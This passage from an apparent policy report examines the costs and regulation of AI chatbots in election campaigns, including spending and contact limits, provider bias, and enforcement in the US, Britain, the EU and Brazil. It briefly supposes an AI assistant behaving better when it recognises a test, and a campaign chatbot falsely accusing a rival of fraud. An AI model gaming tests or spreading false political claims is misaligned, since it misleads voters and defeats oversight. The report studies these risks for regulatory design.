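Five cents is a 2025 price for short conversations, in which the chatbot typically wrote fewer than 300 words in total. A more ambitious system would cost more. Suppose the chatbot sends seven replies of 294 words, the average length in the study of elite debaters, and rereads 3,000 tokens of instructions (about 2,250 words) before each one. At Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 2025 price of $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, each conversation would cost about 13 cents, or $5,200 for the whole district. Drafting 12 versions of every reply and sending the best would raise the total to about $23,000, plus the cost of scoring them. Both totals depend on model prices, but even the higher one is about a third of the British limit.

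So if the campaign had to buy people's attention, the limit would stop it well short of 40,000 conversations. The limit would not restrain a campaign that already had their attention, for example through a large email list or a popular website.

Television would cost about the same as the advertisements that recruit people to chat. Political professionals told Chen and colleagues that unskippable YouTube advertisements, which work much like television, cost $50 per thousand views. At that price, $147,200 buys 2.9 million views, or nearly six per voter.

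### The cost per vote

Chen and colleagues estimated that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 for each voter it persuades, compared with $100 for advertising. The comparison depends heavily on their assumption about how well advertising works outside experiments. Advertisements work less well in real life than in experiments where people have to watch them, so the researchers asked 12 experts how much of the effect would remain. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest answer, 1%, and assumed that the chatbot would keep all of its effect. With the experts' median answer, advertising would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, much less than the chatbot.

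The estimates also assume that conversations persuade five people in a hundred, the lasting effect the researchers found for a policy on college tuition, but voters are harder to persuade about candidates. Under the earlier assumptions for the hypothetical district, the campaign chatbot's conversations would win between 200 and 2,880 votes. Each vote would cost between $33 and $736, depending on how many votes the chatbot won and how the campaign recruited people.

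A campaign may not be able to buy that many conversations, however much it spends. Of the 8,253 people who saw the second Meta advertisement, 73 (0.9%) exchanged at least two messages with the chatbot, almost exactly the reply rate in Wisconsin's court election. At that rate, showing the advertisement to everyone in the district would produce about 4,400 conversations. To get 40,000 replies at the Wisconsin rate, the campaign would have to send 4.4 million texts, almost nine per voter. The texts would cost $132,000 at three cents each, but people who have ignored eight texts are unlikely to answer another.

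Campaigns that use AI to persuade voters may also lose goodwill. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people in the United States and Britain to imagine that a campaigner or an AI chatbot had contacted them about an issue they cared about. The title refers to two penalties, one for trying to persuade people and one for using AI. People may respond differently to a real text than to an imagined contact. But if these penalties exist, a campaign loses goodwill even among voters it never persuades, and that loss won't appear in the spending returns it files.

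### Limits on automated contacts

A legislature could limit the number of people to whom a campaign sends an automated first message, instead of the amount it spends. Voters could still start a conversation with the campaign's chatbot themselves. Capping all conversations would be simpler, but once the chatbot reached the cap, it could not answer people who wrote to ask about the candidate's policies.

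Suppose the cap lets a campaign text 100,000 people in the district, a fifth of the voters. Those texts would start about 900 conversations at the Wisconsin reply rate, but 10,000 at the 10% that one texting firm reported as its best rate. The cap therefore has to be set using actual reply rates, and a legislature should expect to revise it as campaigns get better at writing the first text.

A campaign could evade a contact limit by dividing its texts among friendly groups. Canada's election law already forbids outside groups from splitting up to evade their spending limit, and a contact limit would need the same rule. Supporters' own AI agents are harder to catch, so the count has to cover every account that uses the same campaign's tool. The campaign could also advertise a number for voters to text, so that voters send the first message. But it would have to pay for the advertisements,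 which an ordinary spending limit would cover. A country that can have both limits should therefore keep its spending limit when it adds a contact limit.

### Free AI service as a donation

American law treats a free or discounted service as a contribution equal to the difference between its normal price and the price charged. A corporation may not make one to a federal candidate. An individual may give up to $3,500 per election in the 2026 cycle, which is more than the $2,000 it costs to run the campaign chatbot for a month. In Britain, a party must also count free services worth more than £200 toward its spending limit, at market value.

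The hard part is deciding what the market value covers. If a provider gives a campaign free use of a model, $2,000 is a fair figure. If it also invites its own users to chat with the campaign, it is giving away an audience too. In Chen and colleagues' tests, an audience for 40,000 conversations cost roughly $94,000 to $145,000, so a law that counted only the computing would miss nearly all of the gift's value.

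Providers have legitimate reasons to give campaigns free services. In 2018 the FEC let Microsoft offer campaigns free extra account security because the company offered it to both parties and had commercial reasons for doing so. A provider that wanted to help one side could abuse the same reasoning by offering every campaign a discount that it knew only one was ready to use. To make this harder, the law could require providers to publish any special terms for campaigns before the election year begins.

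Open-weight models leave a bigger gap. Nobody sells the model, so there is no price to discount, and a volunteer can run it at home. American rules do not count an individual's unpaid political activity online as a contribution. That exemption makes sense for someone who writes posts, but it would also cover a volunteer who uses a model to automate thousands of conversations a day. A drafter could limit the exemption to messages that a person writes or approves one by one.

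### Reporting conversations instead of dollars

A spending report would show the cost of running the campaign's chatbot as a $2,000 payment to a software company, which few journalists or rivals would notice. If the campaign also had to report the chatbot's 40,000 conversations, they would know that it had reached 8% of the voters. American courts would be much more likely to accept this reporting requirement than a limit, because the majority in *NRSC v. FEC* relied on disclosure as one of the alternatives to the caps it struck down.

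Campaigns could manipulate the number of conversations they report, because nobody has defined where one conversation ends and the next begins. If a chatbot texts the same voter every day for a month, the campaign could report one conversation or 30. A campaign could also hide how persistent its chatbot is by counting everyone who replied with even a single word. Reports should give both the number of people who replied and the number of messages the chatbot sent them. Phone networks' message counts would show if a campaign reported far fewer messages than it sent.

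### When a provider favors a candidate for free

None of these measures works well against a provider that makes its assistant favor a candidate. The assistant would have answered the 60,000 voters in the district anyway, so favoring the candidate adds nothing to the provider's costs. The campaign pays nothing and may not know about it. The assistant sends no first messages to count, because the voters start the conversations.

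A regulator could try to put a price on the help. The answers are worth $3,000 at five cents per conversation, but between $143,000 and $221,000 at the rate Chen and colleagues paid to get people talking. The provider would be well under the British limit of £17,553 for an outside group in one constituency on the first valuation and far over it on the second. A foreign provider's limit would be only £700 for the whole country, so it would break the law on either valuation. But British law counts an outside group's spending only if people could reasonably regard it as intended to promote a party, a candidate or a policy, and a provider could argue that it had no such intention because its model picked up the bias in training.

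In the United States, *Citizens United* would probably protect a provider that biased its assistant toward a candidate on its own. If the provider had arranged the bias with the candidate, it would have made an illegal corporate contribution, whatever the price, but the FEC would need evidence of the arrangement, such as messages between the company and the campaign. A regulator could test whether the assistant treats candidates equally without setting a price or proving an agreement, so such a test suits this case better than any limit on money.

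## Enforcing a rule before the vote is over

If a test shows that an AI assistant favors one candidate, the result helps the rival only if someone acts on it before election day. Broadcast regulators had the same deadline, but they began a case with a recording, a station's name and a license they could threaten to revoke. In a chatbot case, investigators may need weeks to reach the same starting point.

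### Why stations usually complied

American stations must renew their licenses every eight years, but the FCC has hardly ever refused a renewal. The most famous station to lose its license was WLBT, a television station in Jackson, Mississippi, that was hostile to the civil rights movement. In March 1964, volunteers organized by the United Church of Christ monitored its programs for a week and documented how it treated Black residents. The FCC still renewed the license twice, and a federal appeals court didn't take it away until 1969.

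Five years is far too slow to help a candidate, but the license still mattered because few station owners would risk losing it to avoid giving up a few minutes of airtime. The volunteers in Jackson needed only television sets to monitor broadcasts. Rival campaigns watched each other's broadcasts the same way and complained to the FCC, so it needed few monitors of its own.

### Where a chatbot case breaks down

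Suppose the campaign chatbot in the invented district falsely tells 400 of the 40,000 voters it talks with that the rival candidate is under investigation for fraud. The rival's staff never see the messages, and voters who believe the accusation have no reason to report it.

The rival could ask volunteers to forward whatever the chatbot sends them. With 500 volunteers chosen at random from the district's 500,000 voters, the chance that at least one receives the accusation is 33%. With 2,000, it is about 80%. Volunteers from the rival's own party would be less likely to receive it, because the chatbot targets undecided voters.

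Proving what a chatbot said is harder than proving what a station broadcast. Anyone can fake a screenshot, and repeating a question may not produce the same answer. OpenAI's *Plano de Conformidade* (2026), a compliance plan for Brazil's electoral court, acknowledges this variation and explains that the model's output is partly random. The vendor's transcripts would show what the chatbot said, but the rival needs a court or regulator to get them.

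Even with the transcripts, it may be unclear who is responsible. The campaign may have ordered the accusation, the vendor may have put it in the chatbot's fact sheet, or the model may have invented it. The main scope of OpenAI's plan excludes its developer interface, which other companies use to build products on its models. OpenAI holds those companies responsible for what they build. That is reasonable because OpenAI does not control what a vendor adds, but a rival could spend the last two weeks of a campaign being referred from one company to another. A law can prevent this by making the campaign responsible for everything its chatbot tells voters and letting it recover the cost from the vendor.

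The remedy also differs, because a regulator can order a station not to run an advertisement again but cannot stop a conversation that has already ended. The vendor, however, knows which 400 people received the accusation and can text each of them a correction, which no television station could do. In Ordinance 463 (2026), Brazil's TSE asks platforms to compare the reach of a court-ordered correction with the estimated reach of the original falsehood. OpenAI replied that this has limited application to ChatGPT, which is not a public feed. Still, if the company gave many users the same false answer, it could show those users a correction.

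If no correction arrives in time, a court can only punish the offender or annul the vote. In December 2024, two days before the runoff, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the presidential election after intelligence reports of a coordinated TikTok campaign for the leading candidate, Călin Georgescu. Annulment also cancels the votes of people the campaign never reached, so it makes sense only when the violation is very large.

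### How fast regulators move

| Regulator | Main powers | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| US Federal Election Commission | Investigates and negotiates settlements; usually has to sue if talks fail | Needs four votes to open an investigation; usually finishes long after the election |
| UK Electoral Commission | Fines of up to £20,000 per offense | Months or years |
| National authorities under EU Regulation 2024/900 | Fines of up to 6% of annual income, budget or worldwide turnover | Depends on the country; publishers must handle complaints within 48 hours in the last month |
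| Brazil's TSE | Binding orders and daily fines | Hours or days |

The FEC has six seats, and no party may hold more than three. A person accused in a complaint gets 15 days to respond before the commissioners vote on whether to investigate. At the end of April 2025, the FEC fell below the four members it needs for a quorum, and when 2026 began it had two. Without a quorum, its staff can receive complaints, but nobody can open an investigation or approve a penalty. During an earlier shortage in 2019 and 2020, the backlog grew to more than 400 cases.

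Other American agencies cover only parts of the problem. Schneier and Sanders pointed out in *Who's accountable for AI usage in digital campaign ads?* (2023) that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices false advertising, largely leaves campaigns alone for free speech reasons. They proposed extending the FCC's rules on text messages to interactive AI systems and having Congress give the agency authority over chatbots on websites and apps.

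Britain's Electoral Commission has enough members to act, but its fines are small and it must prove an offense beyond reasonable doubt. It fined Vote Leave, the official campaign to leave the European Union, £61,000 in July 2018, two years after the referendum. The Representation of the People Bill, introduced in February 2026, would raise the maximum fine to £500,000. That would make it harder for a rich campaign to treat fines as a cost of doing business, but it would not speed up investigations.

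The EU's fines are large enough to worry any company. But each country chooses its own authorities, often one for targeting and another for labels, and a company answers mainly to the authorities in the country where it is based. If a company in Dublin breaks the rules during a Portuguese election, the Portuguese authorities may need Irish help. The EU now has a second way to regulate ChatGPT. Souza (2026), in *União Europeia coloca ChatGPT em lista de plataformas sujeitas à fiscalização*, reports that in August the EU put the service under stricter supervision, which requires "systemic" risks to be assessed and reduced. These risks could include biased political answers that nobody paid for, which the advertising regulation mostly does not cover.

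The TSE is much faster. On August 14, 2026, two days before official campaigning began, the TSE (2026) confirmed an injunction in a case about AI content. Its decision distinguished political criticism from factual accusations, which need some basis in reality. During the runoff campaign, prosecutors gave Meta and X five days to explain how they moderated content, according to RedeTV!'s *MPF abre apuração sobre moderação de conteúdo da Meta e X* (2026). On October 23, two days before the vote, a TSE judge gave the same companies 24 hours to answer claims by Lula's side that they had favored accounts supporting Flávio Bolsonaro. Mendes (2026), in *X e Meta têm 24h para esclarecer ao TSE suposto favorecimento*, reports that the judge wanted data on their use of AI, criteria for distributing posts, advertisements and automatic translation.

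Even that deadline left only the day before the vote to read the answers. The court's fine against Meta came 16 days after the runoff. A fast court can order a company to change its system before the vote, but it will rarely have time to establish what the system had been doing.

### Brazil's compliance plans

Brazil tried to do some of this in advance. Article 125-B of the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral's campaign rules requires internet companies to write a plan for meeting their election duties, with deadlines and measurable indicators. Ordinance 463 applies this requirement to services with more than five million monthly users in Brazil, including AI chatbots, and lets the court ask smaller ones for a simpler plan. Mendes reported that eleven platforms filed. *Empresa criadora do ChatGPT apresenta plano de conformidade para as Eleições 2026* (Souza, 2026) names nine of the companies: OpenAI,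 Google, Kwai, LinkedIn, Mercado Livre, Meta, Telegram, TikTok and X.

The ordinance is well designed in some respects. A company's own assurance that it complies is not enough, and the court can order a technical audit. Companies must report major changes to their services within 48 hours, and approval of a plan does not protect a company that later breaks the law.

The timetable was much too tight. The court published the ordinance on July 30, and the plans were due on August 16, the day campaigning began. If the court wanted more information, it had to give a company at least ten working days to provide it, or two weeks of a seven-week campaign. On September 14, less than three weeks before the first round, the court was still reviewing the plans. The companies' final reports are due on December 19, eight weeks after the runoff.

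The public also cannot see the most useful parts. A plan must describe how the company tests its safeguards, but the ordinance keeps the results confidential so that nobody can use them to get around the safeguards. OpenAI's public version explains that ChatGPT is trained to avoid taking political sides and that filters check for misuse, but it does not show how often either fails. The deadlines for handling candidates' complaints are blacked out, whereas a candidate with a complaint about an American station knows how long the rules allow. OpenAI treats candidates like any other user if it cannot verify their identity, for example through a party email address.

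Telegram's three-page *Plano de Conformidade* (2026) commits the company to obeying court orders on time and measuring its compliance rate, but the public version gives no target.

The penalties are the weakest part. A company without an approved plan can lose its accreditation to sell election advertising, but Bahia Notícias names only Meta and Kwai as sellers. OpenAI bans political advertisements, so this penalty wouldn't affect it. The court also lacks the staff to check every plan, so in practice somebody else has to find a violation and sue.

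### Prosecutors and the burden of proof

Four civil society groups, including Artigo 19, asked electoral prosecutors in July to sue over ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. The Procuradoria-Geral Eleitoral's *Recomendação PGE nº 2* (2026) had urged platforms that same month to follow the election rules. The prosecutors opened an inquiry instead of suing. They wrote to the companies behind those four chatbots, and to those behind Claude and Perplexity, asking them to respond to outside studies of the chatbots' answers. On August 27 they asked the TSE what it had learned from its meetings with the companies, Bahia Notícias reported in early September.

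The inquiry depended on tests by outsiders. The groups relied on a June report by an observatory run by Data Privacy Brasil and Aláfia Lab, and the prosecutors added ITS Rio's study and tests by journalists at the news site Jota. Outside researchers did the job that rival campaigns do for broadcasting. But more than a month passed between the groups' complaint and the prosecutors' letter to the TSE, and the campaign before the first round lasted seven weeks that year.

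A new power could make some cases easier to prove. Under Article 9-I of the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral's rules, a judge may reverse the burden of proof in a dispute about synthetic content when the accuser would have great technical difficulty showing manipulation. The person responsible for the content then has to show how and at what stage they used AI, and that the information is true. This works well for a disputed video because its maker has the original files.

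Article 9-I does not cover the ban on voting advice, so it would not help a candidate who suspects an assistant is biased. Brazil's general code of civil procedure lets judges shift the burden of proof in other cases where one side has better access to the evidence, but a candidate cannot count on a judge doing so. A simpler method is to order the company to treat candidates equally and report how it has done so. In the Meta case, several findings went against the company because it could not prove it had obeyed. A drafter could write this into the rule by requiring the provider to explain any gap above a stated size within two days of an outside test showing it.

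### The fake Biden calls in New Hampshire

On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters got a call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. It told them to save their vote for November, falsely implying that they couldn't vote in both elections. The caller ID showed the number of Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party, who was helping a write-in campaign for Biden.

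The calls were easy to detect because people recognized the voice and the number, and some called Sullivan to complain. Phone companies keep records of the calls they pass on, and by February 6 the state's attorney general had named the Texas company that transmitted these. But the records did not show who had ordered the calls. That came out later in February, when Paul Carpenter, a magician from New Orleans, told NBC News that the political consultant Steve Kramer had paid him $150 to make the recording. Kramer, who had worked for Biden's rival Dean Phillips, then admitted it. Phillips's campaign said it had known nothing about the calls.

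The FCC used two older laws. On February 8 it ruled that an AI-generated voice counts as an "artificial" voice under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, which restricts robocalls. In September it fined Kramer $6 million under the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009 for displaying Sullivan's number as the caller ID. Lingo Telecom, which had put the calls on the phone network and vouched for the false number, paid $1 million to settle.

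New Hampshire also prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. Kramer said he meant the calls as a warning about AI, and the defense argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the national Democratic Party had refused to recognize it. In June 2025, nearly 17 months after the calls, a jury acquitted him on every count.

The old telephone laws worked, and they let the FCC avoid the constitutional fights over deepfake laws, because the fine punished a false phone number rather than a political message. A company in the calling chain also had money and a business to protect. But the fine came eight months after the primary, and if the person fined refuses to pay, the FCC cannot collect the money itself and the Justice Department has to sue for it.

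The laws would be much less useful against a campaign chatbot that sends text messages. The 1991 law's restrictions on artificial voices don't apply to text. That law also restricts automatic dialing systems, but in 2021 the Supreme Court limited that term to equipment that generates phone numbers randomly or in sequence, and campaigns text people from voter lists. A campaign that uses its own number and names itself breaks neither law, whatever its chatbot tells the voter.

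### Testing from outside

For general-purpose assistants, the best substitute for a rival watching television is a tester who poses as a voter. In October 2026 the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven chatbots on the practical details of voting in the US midterms. McQue's article for NPR reports that 14% of the answers were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

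Anthropic objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it got comparable results on the website. Testers like the developer interface because a program can send it thousands of questions, but voters use an app, where the company may add instructions, filters and web searches. Results from the developer interface can therefore overstate the app's errors, or understate them if the company's additions cause new ones.

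A tester can settle this by repeating a random sample of the test questions in the app. If 200 repeated questions give an error rate of one in three, the margin of error is about 6.5 percentage points. That result is precise enough to show that the problem affects voters, and one person can produce it in a few days.

A new test account has no history, while a real voter's assistant may remember months of conversations and adapt to them. The researchers at Eko partly solved this problem by posing as voters with different politics. A company could also recognize the tests and make its assistant behave better during them, as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars in emissions laboratories until regulators found out in 2015. Volunteers who share answers from their own accounts are much harder to recognize.

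Companies can also shut testers out. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political advertisements with the help of volunteers, saying their software broke its privacy rules. A law that relies on outside tests should forbid providers from blocking accredited testers. It could also give testers an official role. Article 9-J of the Brazilian rules lets electoral courts sign agreements with universities with expertise in AI and digital evidence, so a court could have testers ready before the campaign starts.

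### What logs would add

Testing an assistant shows what it can tell voters, but a provider's logs are needed to see what it actually told them and how many received it. In the Meta case, journalists' requests revealed that the assistant treated the candidates differently, but only Meta's data showed how large the difference was. Logs would also reveal problems that nobody thought to test for.

An American copyright case shows how much material this involves. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023, and in November 2025 a judge ordered the company to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that nearly all were irrelevant to the case. At the rates Anthropic reported for Claude in September 2026, a sample of that size would include roughly 100,000 conversations about elections and only 2,000 requests for voting advice. Investigators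 would also receive the other 19.9 million conversations, many of them about people's health, work and marriages.

The political conversations are the most dangerous to collect. They may show whom people plan to vote for and what they fear from the government, and a government could use them to find its critics. As with the campaign chatbot's transcripts, removing names would not fully protect the voters.

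A regulator can learn most of what it needs without reading conversations. It could write the questions, such as how often the assistant refused requests about each candidate, and have an independent auditor answer them using data on the provider's servers. Only totals would leave those servers, and the auditor would withhold any total based on a handful of people. If the totals looked suspicious, a judge could allow the auditor to read a small sample of conversations. The provider would have to keep the relevant records until the deadline for election challenges, which creates a privacy risk because stored records can leak.

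### Beyond the provider's reach

None of this works if there is no provider to question, as when a campaign runs an open-weight model on a rented server. Ordinance 463 also exempts platforms for developing and sharing open-source software.

Foreign operators are hard to punish even after investigators identify them. In 2018, American prosecutors charged 13 Russians with interfering in the 2016 election through fake social media accounts, and none has stood trial. Another gap is that Brazil's campaign rules largely exempt private messages. Telegram says in its plan that it does not monitor private conversations, which the Brazilian constitution protects. Catching a few chatbots would not justify removing that protection for everyone.

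But whoever runs a persuasive model still needs accounts, phone numbers or advertising to reach many voters, and a regulator can find the companies that control all three. The campaign chatbot, for example, would have to send millions of texts to get its 40,000 conversations. American phone carriers require bulk senders to register, and they block those that don't. Telegram ties each account to a confirmed phone number, and by default only people who know a user's number can contact them first. A regulator can therefore apply the rule at the point of delivery, whatever model writes the messages and whatever country it runs in.

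Controls on delivery work well against crude mass texting, but a determined operator can get around them. In September 2025 the US Secret Service found a network around New York with more than 100,000 SIM cards, each of which can supply a separate phone number. Social media accounts are even easier to get. For several months ending in early 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich used AI to post more than 1,700 comments on a Reddit debating forum under invented identities. The forum's users found out only after the researchers told the moderators. These controls make large operations more expensive and easier to notice, but a slow operation that stays small in each place will probably get through.

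### When the enforcer takes sides

The faster and stronger a regulator is, the more damage it can do if it favors a candidate. An order issued three days before a vote to change an AI assistant's answers could determine what millions of people read, and a reversal on appeal would come too late.

The United States has tried two ways of organizing regulators. The FEC is evenly split, so neither party can punish the other without at least one vote from outside its own members, but the commission often deadlocks. The FCC can act with a simple majority, and the president chooses its chair. The dispute over talk shows showed how quickly people come to see such an agency as a weapon, even when its legal argument is reasonable. The FEC's partisan balance may not last. In February 2025 President Trump removed Ellen Weintraub, a Democratic member of the commission, who said the removal was illegal.

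Brazil leaves enforcement to judges. Three of the TSE's seven members come from the Supreme Court, two come from another high court, and two are lawyers whom Brazil's president picks from a list drawn up by the Supreme Court. The Meta decision is some evidence that they can apply the law without favoring a party. Jair Bolsonaro appointed the TSE's president, Kassio Nunes Marques, to the Supreme Court, yet the ruling in favor of Lula's coalition was unanimous. But the same judges wrote the rules, issued the orders and imposed the fine, so a partisan majority would face few checks.

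Dividing the work would reduce that risk. A university or audit office could run the tests, with the questions and the permitted gap between candidates published before the campaign. The regulator could act only on a failed test, and a court would hear any appeal within two days. The regulator could still ignore a friendly company's failed test, so candidates should also be able to take the results to court.
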